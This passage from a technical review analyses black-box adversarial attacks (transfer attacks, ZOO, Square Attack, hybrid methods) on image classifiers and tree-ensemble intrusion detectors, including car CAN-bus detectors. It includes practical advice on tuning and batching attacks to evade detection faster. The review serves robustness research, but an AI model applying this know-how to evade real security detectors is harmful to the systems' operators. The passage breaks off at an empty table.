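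| Attack on the substitute | ResNet-50 (substitute) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| MEF | 99.3% | 95.3% | 91.4% | 68.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 90.6% |

Taking ten steps instead of one doubles success on the substitute but nearly halves it on Inception-v3. The ten-step attack overfits, exploiting details of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. The later methods try to avoid this. MEF looks for images whose neighbours also fool the substitute, and OPS computes its gradients under many random transformations and perturbations. With OPS, an attacker who never queries Inception-v3 can fool it about as often as Square Attack did with an average of 197 queries, although Square Attack had a slightly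 tighter perturbation limit of 0.05.

Some of these figures overstate the attacks' success, because Wang and colleagues count any wrong label as a success, even on images that the target would have misclassified anyway. Against one adversarially trained network, nearly every attack scores between 39% and 51%, including those that hardly transfer to other targets, so most of that score is probably the network's ordinary error. Most published transfer results also use substitutes and targets with overlapping training sets, according to *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025), and a real attacker may not be able to arrange that overlap.

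*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used a tighter limit of 4/255 and counted only changes in the target's prediction as successes. Its strongest pure transfer attack, LGV, gathers variants of the substitute by training it further at a high learning rate. LGV fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of images, but an adversarially trained one on only 2.9%. Square Attack, which doesn't use a substitute, fooled the adversarially trained model on 16.1%.

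An attacker can recover some of this loss by using a substitute that is also adversarially trained. This raised the GHOST attack's success rate from 0.53% to 8.16% against Swin-L, one of the most robust networks in the test. Against an undefended target, the same change lowered GHOST's success rate from 49.4% to 18.0%. The target's size mattered much less. The LGV attack succeeded on 1.03% of images against Swin-L and 0.91% against Swin-B, which has the same defence but less than half as many parameters.

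Targeted examples are harder to transfer because both models have to predict the particular wrong class the attacker chose. Wang and colleagues allow targeted attacks 300 iterations instead of ten. Success rates can drop even between very similar models. In *Constraining Adversarial Attacks on Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Alhussien, Aleroud and colleagues (2024) tested two networks that classify internet traffic and have the same layers but different optimisers. Untargeted examples fooled the first network 99.99% of the time and the second 99.80% of the time, while targeted examples made with the same attack transferred less well.

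### Correcting the substitute with queries

A hybrid attack takes search directions from the substitute and corrects them with queries to the target. If the cosine of the angle between the substitute's gradient and the target's is α, the substitute's gradient captures a share α² of the squared length of the target's gradient. Since q random directions capture a share q/d on average, the substitute's gradient is as useful as α²d random directions. On Inception-v3, a cosine of only 0.1 makes it as useful as 2,682 random directions, which would take about 5,400 queries to measure. Measuring the slope along the substitute's gradient takes two queries, so an attacker wastes only those two if the direction turns out not to help.

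Label-only attacks can use the same idea. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) introduces Prior-OPT, which searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest. To test a small change of direction, it submits one image at the current distance and checks whether the label is still wrong. Random changes are all about equally well aligned with the true gradient, so the attack can add them up, each with a plus or minus sign. The substitute's gradient may be far better aligned, but adding it in the same way would give it no extra weight. Prior-OPT therefore combines the random directions first and handles the substitute's gradient separately.

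Other hybrids use substitutes to shrink the search space. BASES attacks a weighted group of substitutes, ten in Djilani and colleagues' tests, and uses the target's outputs to adjust the weights, so it searches over ten numbers instead of hundreds of thousands of pixel values. TREMBA trains a generator on the substitutes and searches over the generator's short input. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes several similar methods, including DifAttack, which trains an autoencoder to separate the adversarial part of an image from its visible content and then optimises only the adversarial part. These methods require one-off training that a direct attack doesn't need.

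Cai and colleagues (2022) introduced BASES in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* and reported more than 90% success in targeted attacks on ImageNet networks with an average of three queries per image, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods. The saving in time is smaller because BASES runs a complete white-box attack on the substitutes before each query.

It also depends on having substitutes that resemble the target. At 4/255, Djilani and colleagues measured success rates of 81.1% for BASES and 89.6% for TREMBA on the ordinary ResNet-50, neither higher than LGV's. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, the rates were 2.8% for BASES and 3.6% for TREMBA. Quadrupling the query budgets did not close the gap. Both hybrids search only among perturbations that their substitutes suggest, so further queries help little if none of those perturbations works.

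### Transfer between neural networks and trees

Tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so one option is to attack a neural network and hope that the adversarial examples also fool the trees. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, tried this on classifiers that detect malicious network traffic. Examples made on a small neural network fooled other networks about half the time on average, but fooled XGBoost only 0.64% of the time on one dataset and 3.40% on another. They attribute the difference to trees and networks learning very different decision boundaries.

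Aoudi and Al-Aqrabi, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of AI Intrusion Detection Systems Using Automated Traffic Generation*, report a higher figure for a random forest, which was fooled by 19.5% of the examples made using a neural network. The same kind of examples fooled another neural network up to 68.7% of the time. But the forest's accuracy was 80.49% in all six tests, whether the perturbation limit was 0.01 or 0.05 and whether the attack took one step or many. It would be odd for a gradient to have exactly the same effect each time, so the errors may come from something the tests shared, such as the step that returns altered traffic to valid ranges.

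The evidence that trees are more vulnerable than this comes from *Analysis of Transferable Adversarial Evasion Attack Detection in IoT and Industrial ADS*, by Meskini, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025). They tested four tree ensembles and two neural networks on two anomaly-detection tasks, one using records from electric-vehicle chargers and the other using sensor readings from a simulated clean room. The attacker had the training data and used it to train a small neural network as the substitute. The table shows the share of anomalies each model detected before and after a ten-step-style momentum attack with a limit of 0.31.

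| Model | Chargers, before | Chargers, after | Clean room, before | Clean room, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 92.1% | 68.5% | 97.8% | 85.1% |
| LightGBM | 89.2% | 65.5% | 96.3% | 85.1% |
| Random forest | 91.0% | 67.7% | 95.5% | 84.3% |
| XGBoost | 90.8% | 68.0% | 97.0% | 81.3% |
| Smaller network (MLP) | 92.7% | 77.6% | 58.2% | 56.0% |
| Deeper network (DNN) | 72.5% | 60.0% | 47.8% | 47.0% |

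The trees lost more than the networks in both tasks, although the networks in the clean room missed about half the anomalies even before the attack. The changes were also large. If the features run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.31 allows changes of nearly a third of the range, and some random changes of that size would also push an input across a split. With a limit of 0.01, none of the tree ensembles lost more than half a percentage point on the charger data. XGBoost was an exception in the clean room, where its detection rate fell from 97.0% to 90.3% at that limit.

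Transfer from a tree to other models looks no easier. Alhussien and colleagues ran ZOO on a single decision tree that classified network traffic, and it fooled the tree only 19.5% of the time. The same examples fooled a gradient-boosted ensemble 1.7% of the time and a neural network 0.4% of the time. ZOO is badly suited to transfer because its usual settings produce examples that only just fool the first model, so a second model may still classify them correctly. Zhang and colleagues, using their own attack, found that adversarial examples transferred well between random forests and XGBoost, but less well from these to other models.

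Zhang and colleagues' attack, ETA, uses a substitute that combines trees and neural networks. Backpropagation cannot pass through the trees, so ETA estimates the gradient of the whole ensemble along random directions. The evaluations this requires run on the attacker's own machine, so they take time but use no queries to the target. ETA changes only features that are both important to the substitute and easy to exploit, and it keeps the altered traffic within valid ranges. After each step, it gives more weight to the models that the example has not yet fooled.

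On one dataset of network packets, ETA fooled a random forest 62.8% of the time and XGBoost 59.4% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues ran ZOO on an ensemble substitute instead, the resulting examples fooled the random forest 14% of the time and XGBoost 10.3% of the time.

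## How attack time grows with the size of the model

A larger model can slow an attack down by making each query take longer or by making the attack need more queries. In the formula N × t / s, model size can affect the number of queries N, the time t for a single query and the speedup s from batching. Most published timings are totals, so it is easy to attribute a slowdown to the wrong factor.

### Time per query on Inception-v3

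ZOO took about 3 milliseconds per query in both its 20-minute untargeted runs on Inception-v3 and the 260-minute bagel run. In the bagel run, Chen and colleagues enlarged the grid in stages and, after the first enlargement, recalculated the sampling probabilities at every update. An update still took 0.78 seconds on average, compared with 0.80 seconds in the shorter runs. This extra work outside the network therefore took almost no time relative to running the network, and the larger search space lengthened the attack only by requiring more queries.

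Batching helps because part of the cost of a prediction is the same for one image as for many. A simple model of the time per query, when r inputs go in together, is

time per query = a / r + b

Here a is the fixed time for each call to the model and b is the extra time for each input. Chen and colleagues say a single evaluation takes tens of milliseconds. If it took 30 milliseconds, and a batch of 256 took 0.78 seconds, then a was about 27 milliseconds and b about 2.9. A network with twice as much arithmetic per image would have a b of about 5.9 milliseconds. If a stayed the same, a single query would take only 10% longer, but a query in a batch of 256 would take almost twice as long. Model size therefore matters most to an attacker who uses large batches.

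The timings on small images cannot be split up in this way because Chen and colleagues give the maximum number of updates, not the number each run made. An untargeted ZOO attack took 1.38 minutes on MNIST and 3.43 minutes on CIFAR-10, although the limit on updates was three times as high on MNIST. The white-box attack on the same two networks was slower on MNIST, taking 0.48 minutes compared with 0.20 on CIFAR-10. Runs that stopped early could explain the reversal, but checking this would require query counts, which are not available.

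### Larger networks do not clearly need more queries

The convergence theorems give no direct reason to expect that attacking a network with more weights takes more queries. A proper test would run the same attack, with the same perturbation limit, on several networks with the same input size. Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests of Square Attack and the bandit attack are close to this. The table lists the mean query counts from those tests and the approximate number of weights in each network.

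| Network | Input values | Weights | Square Attack, mean queries | Bandit attack, mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 150,528 | 138 million | 31 | 394 |
| ResNet-50 | 150,528 | 26 million | 73 | 727 |
| Inception-v3 | 268,203 | 24 million | 197 | 957 |

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 take images of the same size. VGG-16 has more than five times as many weights, yet both attacks needed only about half as many queries to fool it. Inception-v3 has the fewest weights but needed the most queries, possibly because its input is 1.8 times as large.

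These three networks show no upward trend with size, but three networks of different designs are too few to establish a downward trend. In at least one conflicting result, the label-only DPAttack fooled a large CLIP model less often than ResNet-50 with the same query budget. CLIP also differs from ResNet-50 in its training data and in how it assigns labels, so size may not be the cause.

Training has a much clearer effect than size on how hard a model is to fool. In Djilani and colleagues' tests, adversarial training made ResNet-50 far harder to fool without changing its number of weights.

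An attack that needs fewer queries is not always faster. Square Attack needed 31 queries on VGG-16 and 73 on ResNet-50, but VGG-16, the larger network, does about four times as much arithmetic per image. The 31 queries on VGG-16 therefore took as much arithmetic as about 124 queries on ResNet-50, which is about 1.7 times what the attack on ResNet-50 took.

### Timing ZOO on tree ensembles

Tree ensembles allow a cleaner test, because adding trees changes neither the input nor the design of the model. Barletta, Caivano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Responsible/Trustworthy AI in Multi-Domain Operations for Cyber Social Security*, ran ZOO against intrusion detectors for a car's internal network. A car's control units exchange short messages, called frames, over wiring known as the controller area network (CAN) bus, and the detectors classify each frame. In the paper's scenario, the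 attacker has taken over one control unit and can see the detector's outputs.

The researchers used OTIDS, a public dataset of CAN traffic. They trained a scikit-learn random forest, a scikit-learn gradient-boosting model and an XGBoost model on 60% of the frames (276,810) and attacked another 20% (92,270). They ran everything on one desktop computer with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 2600 processor and 16 GB of memory.

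Barletta and colleagues used the attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library, and changed only three of the attack's default settings. They raised Adam's step size from 0.01 to 0.1 and the probe step h from 0.0001 to 0.2 to get adversarial examples sooner. They also raised the maximum number of updates from 10 to 50 to get examples closer to the original frames.

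They then varied the number of trees in the forest, and the number of boosting rounds in the other two models, up to a little over 100. For each setting they recorded the time needed to generate all 92,270 adversarial examples "after about five minutes of computation". These times must be projections from the first few minutes, because many run to hours and the graphs label them as estimated. The table gives the straight line the researchers fitted for each model, where x is the number of trees or rounds, and the times that line implies.

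| Model | Fitted time in seconds | Time at x = 10 | Time at x = 100 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1,243.65x + 8,876.2 | 5.9 hours | 37.0 hours | 6.3-fold |
| Gradient boosting | 24.93x + 6,704.1 | 1.9 hours | 2.6 hours | 32% |
| XGBoost | 33.25x + 31,375 | 8.8 hours | 9.6 hours | 9% |

A second paper from the group, *Leveraging Trustworthy AI for Automotive Security in Multi-Domain Operations* (Barletta, Caivano and colleagues, 2025), gives the same three lines down to the last digit. It reports the same measurements again, so the agreement is not a replication.

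### What the fitted lines show

Barletta and colleagues conclude that attack time is proportional to the number of trees in the forest and to the number of rounds in gradient boosting, but not to the number of rounds in XGBoost. They therefore recommend larger forests to deter attacks.

Attack time grows more slowly than the number of trees for all three models. With ten times as many trees, the attack takes 6.3 times as long on the forest, a third longer on gradient boosting and 9% longer on XGBoost.

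XGBoost's line is also the steeper of the two boosting lines. Each extra round adds 33.25 seconds to the total for XGBoost and 24.93 seconds for gradient boosting. XGBoost's growth looks negligible because its fixed cost is nearly five times as large. Dividing the fitted lines by 92,270 gives the time per adversarial example:

| Model | Fixed time per example | Added by each tree or round | Fixed share of the total at x = 100 |
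|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96 ms | 13.5 ms | 7% |
| Gradient boosting | 73 ms | 0.27 ms | 73% |
| XGBoost | 340 ms | 0.36 ms | 90% |

If the linear trends continued beyond the range tested, the part of the attack time that grows with model size would equal the fixed part at about 7 trees for the forest, 269 rounds for gradient boosting and 944 rounds for XGBoost.

The XGBoost slope may still be unreliable. Neither paper reports a measure of fit, a margin of error or repeated runs. Between 10 and 100 rounds, the fitted time for XGBoost rises by about 3,000 seconds from a base of more than 31,000, so a 5% error in one projection would be more than half of the rise. For gradient boosting, the same percentage error would be about 400 seconds, against a rise of 2,244. Even if each extra round added the same attack time for both models, the XGBoost graph would look much less like a straight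 line.

Errors of that size are quite possible, because five minutes is enough to attack only a small share of the 92,270 frames. At the fitted speeds, that share is about 3,000 frames with 100 rounds of gradient boosting, 800 with XGBoost and 210 with a forest of 100 trees. If those frames were easier or harder to attack than the rest, the projection would be wrong by the same proportion.

### Why a small call costs so much

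Passing one row of a table through a decision tree takes a few comparisons, and a modern processor finishes each in well under a microsecond. Yet the time for the attack on gradient boosting includes a fixed 73 milliseconds per example, most of which is probably overhead. Before a Python library scores anything, it checks the input, converts it to the right format, reserves memory for the output and sometimes starts several threads. It does this once per call, however many rows the call contains.

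The formula for Inception-v3 carries over to trees with one change, since the work for each row grows with the number of trees, m:

time per row = a / r + b × m

Suppose each call to the model has a fixed overhead of 2 milliseconds and each tree takes 0.001 milliseconds per row. With 100 trees, a call with a single row takes 2.1 milliseconds. Doubling the number of trees raises that to 2.2 milliseconds, an increase of about 5%. If each call contains 1,000 rows, the time per row falls to 0.102 milliseconds with 100 trees and 0.202 milliseconds with 200. Batching makes the attack about 20 times faster on the smaller model, but doubling the number of trees then nearly doubles the time.

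The 20-fold gap in this example is realistic. In the tests reported in scikit-learn's manual, predicting in bulk is always faster than predicting one row at a time, and for some models it is 10 to 100 times faster.

Overhead can also help explain why one more tree in a forest adds 50 times as much attack time as one more round of gradient boosting. Depth explains part of the gap. By default, scikit-learn lets the trees in a forest grow until they separate the training data, but limits the trees in gradient boosting to a depth of 3. Even trees 30 levels deep, though, would take only ten times as many comparisons as trees of depth 3. The rest of the gap is probably overhead, because scikit-learn's forest code calls each tree separately from Python, while its gradient-boosting code goes through all the trees in one compiled loop.

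The cause of the large fixed part of XGBoost's attack time is less certain. XGBoost's Python interface has to prepare the data for a separate compiled library, which may be slow for very small calls. The attack may also have made more calls before it stopped. Barletta and colleagues measured neither the time per call nor the number of calls, so their data fit both explanations.

### How ART groups its queries

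Two settings in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) control how many rows go into one call. batch_size is the number of examples the program attacks at the same time, and nb_parallel is the number of coordinates it probes for each example before an update. The ART manual gives defaults of 1 for batch_size and 128 for nb_parallel, and advises raising nb_parallel rather than batch_size because the program already handles the coordinate probes together.

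That advice suits images, which have thousands of coordinates, but a table may have only ten or twenty. Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.zeroth_order_optimization*, a module from another open-source library that closely follows ART's design, raises an error if a user attacks tabular data with a batch size other than 1. ART's own example code for scikit-learn forests also sets batch_size to 1, with one or ten coordinates at a time. With a batch size of 1, the program finishes one row before it starts the next, even when the table has 92,270 rows.

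Each update in the Holistic AI code calls the model twice. The first call scores 2 × nb_parallel rows, each a copy of the example with one chosen coordinate raised or lowered by the probe step. The code then updates the coordinates and makes a second call, with one row, to check whether the label has changed. One update therefore takes 2 × nb_parallel + 1 queries.

The number of updates varies from example to example. When the limit is 50, the program compares the objective with an earlier value at every fifth update and gives up if it has not fallen by at least 0.01%. The earliest it can stop is after six updates. If ART works in the same way, one example in Barletta and colleagues' experiment took between 12 and 100 calls, and the number of queries depended on nb_parallel:

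| nb_parallel | Queries per update | Queries per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18 to 150 |
| 10 | 21 | 126 to 1,050 |
| 128 | 257 | 1,542 to 12,850 |

The papers by Barletta and colleagues give neither nb_parallel nor the number of columns in the data. Their description implies the default nb_parallel of 128, but that would probably not have run. The program picks distinct coordinates, so it cannot probe 128 of them in a table with fewer than 128 columns. ART's release notes, which Safety CLI reproduces, list an error message for this mistake from version 1.6.1. A classic CAN frame has an identifier and at most eight bytes of data, so they must have lowered the setting unless they expanded each frame into many more columns.

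The whole attack could therefore have taken between 1.7 million and 1.2 billion queries, a 700-fold range. Dividing the 37 hours for the largest forest by a guessed number of queries would give a nearly meaningless time per query.

The range for calls is narrower because it does not depend on nb_parallel. Dividing the fixed time by 12 to 100 calls gives 0.7 to 6 milliseconds per call for gradient boosting and 3.4 to 28 milliseconds for XGBoost. A few milliseconds is plausible overhead for a Python call. Some of that time is spent in the attack program rather than the model. For example, the Holistic AI code passes every table through an image-resizing function before each prediction, even though the size does not change.

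### More trees may also change the number of queries

The early stop makes it harder to say why the forest's attack time rises. If neither probe changes the score, the estimated slope is zero and the example doesn't move. If this happens at every update, the objective never falls and the program stops after six updates. A forest with more trees has more places where its score can change, so the attack may run for longer, in which case N would rise along with t.

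Slower calls are a more likely cause of the forest's longer attack time than extra updates. Extra updates could account for the whole increase, since going from 6 updates to 50 multiplies the number of calls by 8.3, and the attack time rose 6.3-fold. But the number of updates would have to level off as more examples reached the limit of 50, and the attack time keeps rising in a nearly straight line up to 100 trees. This is what would happen if every tree added the same amount of work to each call. A counter in the attack program would have shown which explanation is right.

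ART's default for the constant c, which weighs success against distortion, also affects the early stop. The default is 0.001, and the program tries no other value unless told to. The Holistic AI code uses the gap between two probabilities as its classification loss, without ZOO's logarithms, so after multiplication by c that part of the objective can never exceed 0.001. Adam's first step at Barletta and colleagues' settings moves a feature by about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared distance. An update can therefore bring a frame closer to misclassification and still raise the objective, and the program may then stop. How often this happened would depend on the model and the frame, and it would affect the success rate as well as the time.

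### A faster program for the same attack

An attacker could replace ART's loop with a program that attacks 1,000 frames side by side and puts all their probes into the same call. It would make the same number of queries and apply the same updates, but it would incur the fixed overhead of each call once for all 1,000 frames.

If all the fixed time in the fitted lines is overhead of this kind, removing it would cut the time for XGBoost with 100 rounds from 9.6 hours to 56 minutes, and the time for gradient boosting from 2.6 hours to 42 minutes. XGBoost with 10 rounds would take about 6 minutes, so going from 10 to 100 rounds would multiply the time by about nine, whereas with ART's loop it added only 9%. The weak relationship that Barletta and colleagues found for XGBoost may therefore be due more to the attack program than to XGBoost itself.

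The forest should also speed up, since each tree would process thousands of rows per call, making its overhead per row almost zero. The fitted line does not show how large the speedup would be, because it combines that overhead with each tree's actual computation.

Batching is harder when the model runs somewhere else. A detector inside a car may accept only one frame at a time, and an online service adds a connection delay to every request. If that delay is 50 milliseconds, going from 10 to 100 rounds of XGBoost would add at most about 3 milliseconds to each request, based on the figures above, so the attack time would depend almost entirely on the number of requests.

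### Retraining times and success rates

The second paper also measures how long the defender needs for adversarial training, or retraining the model with adversarial examples added to its data. The training set had 461,350 frames, including the 92,270 adversarial ones. The fitted time in seconds was 1.41x − 14.28 for the forest and 6.01x + 57.23 for gradient boosting, where x is the number of trees or boosting rounds. When x is 100, that is about 2 minutes for the forest and 11 minutes for gradient boosting.

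Barletta and colleagues compare these minutes with the hours that the attack takes and conclude that the defender has ample time to respond. But the retraining times leave out the time needed to generate the adversarial examples used in retraining. A defender who used the same program on the same computer would need 37 hours to generate the examples for a forest of 100 trees, and then 2 minutes to retrain it. The defender could generate the examples before any attack, or generate fewer of them.

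The attack took 37 hours and training took 2 minutes, which is further evidence of overhead. ART's loop attacked about 88 frames in the time it took to build 100 trees from 461,350 frames.

Neither paper reports how often the attack succeeded at each model size. The researchers cite an earlier study of theirs in which ZOO lowered the weighted accuracy of such models by about 70%, but that study used each model in its default configuration. The time for 92,270 outputs is therefore not the time for 92,270 successful adversarial examples. If the attack succeeded on 40% of frames with 10 trees and 80% with 100, the larger forest would take 6.3 times as long to attack, but only 3.1 times as long per success. If those success rates were reversed, it would take 12.5 times as long per success.

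## Why gradient estimates fail on decision trees

ZOO estimates a slope from the scores at two nearby inputs. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021), a paper on attacks against text models, states that such estimates can be used on an unknown function, but that the function should be smooth. A tree ensemble's score is piecewise-constant, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and does not exist at the jumps. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, conclude that most efficient attacks do not apply to such models. Several studies have still fooled tree models with ZOO, because a finite difference can measure a jump even where the gradient is zero, if the probe step is long enough to cross it.

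### A tree with one split

Suppose a tree has a single split, on feature x. It gives the input's original class a probability of 0.9 if x is at most 0.50, and 0.2 if x is higher. The input has x = 0.43, so raising x by slightly more than 0.07 changes the label.

With ZOO's original probe step, h = 0.0001, the probes go to 0.4301 and 0.4299. Both return 0.9, so the estimated slope is

(0.9 − 0.9) / 0.0002 = 0

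With h = 0.2, the probes go to 0.63 and 0.23, on opposite sides of the split:

(0.2 − 0.9) / 0.4 = −1.75

The minus sign correctly shows that raising x lowers the score. The estimate's size is less useful, because a split at 0.44 or 0.62 would also have given −1.75.

Repeating the short probe doesn't help, because the model returns the same two scores every time. The attacker has to lengthen the probe step or start from a different point.

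Even with the right direction, the attack needs eight updates of 0.01 to move x past the split, and the distance term in ZOO's objective pulls x back towards 0.43 throughout. If the attack measures its progress by the gap between the two class probabilities, the hinge loss drops from 0.8 to zero at the split. The estimated slope of this part of the objective is then −0.8c / 0.4 = −2c. After x has moved by δ, the squared distance has a slope of 2δ. The two slopes cancel at δ = c, so small steps carry x across the split only if c is above about 0.07. With the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) default of c = 0.001, x would stay close to where it started.

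A larger update avoids this problem. With the settings that Barletta and colleagues used on vehicle data, h = 0.2 and η = 0.1, the long probe would detect the split and Adam's first update would move x past it, from 0.43 to 0.53.

### Two features that have to move together

A longer probe step does not help if the score changes only when two features cross their splits together. Suppose a tree's top split sends inputs with x₁ ≤ 0.50 to a leaf with a score of 0.9. The rest go to a split on x₂, which gives a score of 0.9 if x₂ ≤ 0.50 and 0.2 otherwise. The input has x₁ = x₂ = 0.43, and the probe step h is 0.2.

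| Probe | x₁ | x₂ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ raised | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| x₁ lowered | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.9 |
| x₂ raised | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.9 |
| x₂ lowered | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| Both raised | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.2 |

ZOO makes only the first four probes, so it estimates both slopes as zero, although raising each feature by 0.08 would change the label.

Two leaves of a trained tree rarely have exactly the same score. If crossing the first split alone lowered the score to 0.88, ZOO would raise x₁, and a probe of x₂ could then find the other split. If crossing it raised the score to 0.95, ZOO would lower x₁, moving it away from the split.

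Random directions can reveal the drop because they move both features at once. Raising both past 0.50 requires both entries of the direction to exceed 0.35. If the entries are normally distributed with variance 1, this happens 13% of the time. Each pair of probes also tests the opposite direction, which doubles the chance of detecting the drop to 26%.

ETA, the transfer attack by Zhang and colleagues, scales each random direction to a length of 1, so each feature moves less when the table has more features. With 48 features, a typical entry in the direction is about 0.14, so a probe step of 0.2 moves a typical feature by about 0.03. In this example, that would usually be too small to cross either split.

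### What a finite difference measures on a tree

The difference between two scores of a piecewise-constant function is the sum of the jumps between them. With the other features held fixed, ZOO's estimate for feature i is therefore

ĝᵢ = (sum of the jumps between xᵢ − h and xᵢ + h) / 2h

The estimate is zero if there are no jumps in that interval or if the jumps cancel out.

Most of a tree's splits produce no jump for a given input. A tree of depth 6 has up to 63 splits, but an input passes only six of them on its way to a leaf. Changing one feature sends the input to a different leaf only if the change crosses the threshold of one of those six splits. In the two-feature example, the split on x₂ was not on the input's path, so probing x₂ alone had no effect.

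Take a boosted ensemble with 200 trees of depth 6 and a table with 48 features. An input passes at most 1,200 splits, or 25 per feature on average. If the 25 splits were evenly spaced over a range of four units, they would be 0.16 apart. The number of splits between a pair of probes would then be:

| Probe step h | Distance between probes | Average number of splits between them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.00125 |
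| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.125 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.5 |

With h = 0.0001, probing all 48 features would produce a non-zero slope only about once in 17 attempts. These figures are only a guide because real splits cluster, but they help explain why a probe step that suits a neural network can fail on trees.

A probe step can also be too long. Suppose the score is 0.9 between 0.30 and 0.50 and 0.2 on both sides. From x = 0.43, probes with h = 0.2 land at 0.63 and 0.23 and both return 0.2. The estimate is zero, although a large enough move in either direction would succeed. With h = 0.1, the probes land at 0.53 and 0.33 and return 0.2 and 0.9, so the estimate correctly shows that raising x lowers the score. The best step is slightly longer than the distance to the nearest useful split, but the attacker does not know that distance. Trying several step sizes multiplies the number of queries.

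The right step size also depends on the feature's units. A step of 0.2 is long for a feature that runs from 0 to 1, but barely changes a byte count in the thousands. For a yes/no feature stored as 0 or 1, the step h has to exceed 0.5 to cross a split at 0.5. An RBC Borealis tutorial that applies black-box gradient estimates to an XGBoost model uses a medical dataset with 30 continuous measurements because the attack has to ignore categorical features.

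### Why a larger forest may be easier to follow

Averaging many trees replaces a few large jumps with many small ones. In a forest of 100 trees, for example, each tree might have one split on x that lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.2. If the splits are 0.002 apart between 0.40 and 0.60, the forest's average score falls by 0.007 at each split. It falls by 0.7 over a distance of 0.2, so its overall slope is −3.5.

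At x = 0.43 on the forest, probes with h = 0.01 have ten splits between them, so the estimate is −0.07 / 0.02 = −3.5, the same as the overall slope. On the single tree with a split at 0.50, the same probes would give an estimate of zero. With h = 0.0001, nine out of ten estimates on the forest are zero, and the tenth is −35, which is ten times too steep but has the right sign.

In a real forest, crossing a split raises the score in some trees and lowers it in others. If the trees place their splits independently, the combined trend grows in proportion to the number of splits between the probes, while the random variation grows with the square root of that number. Quadrupling the number of trees would then double the trend relative to the random variation. Other trees may also split on the two features of the earlier example separately, in which case probes that change one feature at a time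 could produce a measurable change in the score.

A larger forest may therefore take longer to query but return more useful outputs. This is an inference from the shape of the score, not an experimental result. Barletta and colleagues report timings without success rates, so the timings cannot be used to test it.

The same argument applies to boosted ensembles, because they also sum many trees. It depends on how many different split positions the model has. In a forest, deeper trees and random training samples tend to spread out the splits. If successive boosted trees keep splitting at the same values, their jumps add up at those values and leave wide flat regions between them.

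### ZOO and Square Attack on security data

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) compared ZOO with two other black-box attacks on forests and XGBoost models. One of their four datasets describes web pages for detecting phishing, and the other three (UNSW-NB15, NF-ToN-IoT and HIKARI-2021) describe network traffic. They scaled every feature to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then let the attacks change each one by up to 0.3.

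They summarise each attack's effect with the Robustness Index (RI), which is accuracy under attack averaged over a range of perturbation sizes:

RI = (area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 0.3) / 0.3

A higher RI means the attack did less damage. If accuracy fell in a straight line from 1 to 0 as the limit rose to 0.3, the RI would be 0.5. Rajhans and Khawarev measured accuracy at ten limits, including zero.

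| Dataset and model | Accuracy before attack | RI under ZOO | RI under Square Attack | RI under HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
| Phishing, XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15, forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| UNSW-NB15, XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT, forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
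| NF-ToN-IoT, XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021, forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| HIKARI-2021, XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

On the phishing data, ZOO had almost no effect on XGBoost, while Square Attack reduced its RI to 0.362. A test with ZOO alone would have made XGBoost look nearly immune. XGBoost would also have looked more robust than the forest on all four datasets, but under Square Attack it was less robust on three of them.

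A lack of queries does not explain ZOO's failure, because it had a larger query budget than Square Attack. ZOO took 20 steps of d + 1 queries each, which for the 48 phishing features is 980 queries per example at each perturbation size, while Square Attack used 150. HopSkipJump, which uses only predicted labels, ran for eight iterations with 20 random directions each, and Rajhans and Khawarev suggest that this was too few for the datasets with more features.

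The gap between ZOO and Square Attack on XGBoost is repeatable. Over five random seeds, it averaged 0.575 on the phishing data, with a standard deviation of 0.029, and between 0.534 and 0.541 on the other datasets. The table's values come from single runs, with 300 test examples for ZOO and Square Attack and 120 for HopSkipJump, so small differences between them may not be real.

Retraining also suggests that a high RI under ZOO can be misleading. Rajhans and Khawarev added Square Attack's adversarial examples to the phishing training data and retrained XGBoost. The model became much harder to fool with Square Attack's random search (RI rose from 0.372 to 0.755) but slightly easier to fool with ZOO (RI fell from 0.977 to 0.928). They attribute this to a smoother surface, which would fit the argument about many small jumps, but they did not measure the surface.

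### More queries with the same probe

Rajhans and Khawarev then checked whether more queries would help ZOO. In one test, they varied the share of features ZOO probed from 12% to 100%, which took 6 to 48 queries on the phishing data. In the other, they varied the number of steps from 20 to 200 and re-estimated the full gradient after each one. At 49 queries per step, 200 steps on the phishing data take 9,800 queries.

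| Dataset and model | RI as the share of features rises | RI as the number of steps rises |
|---|---|---|
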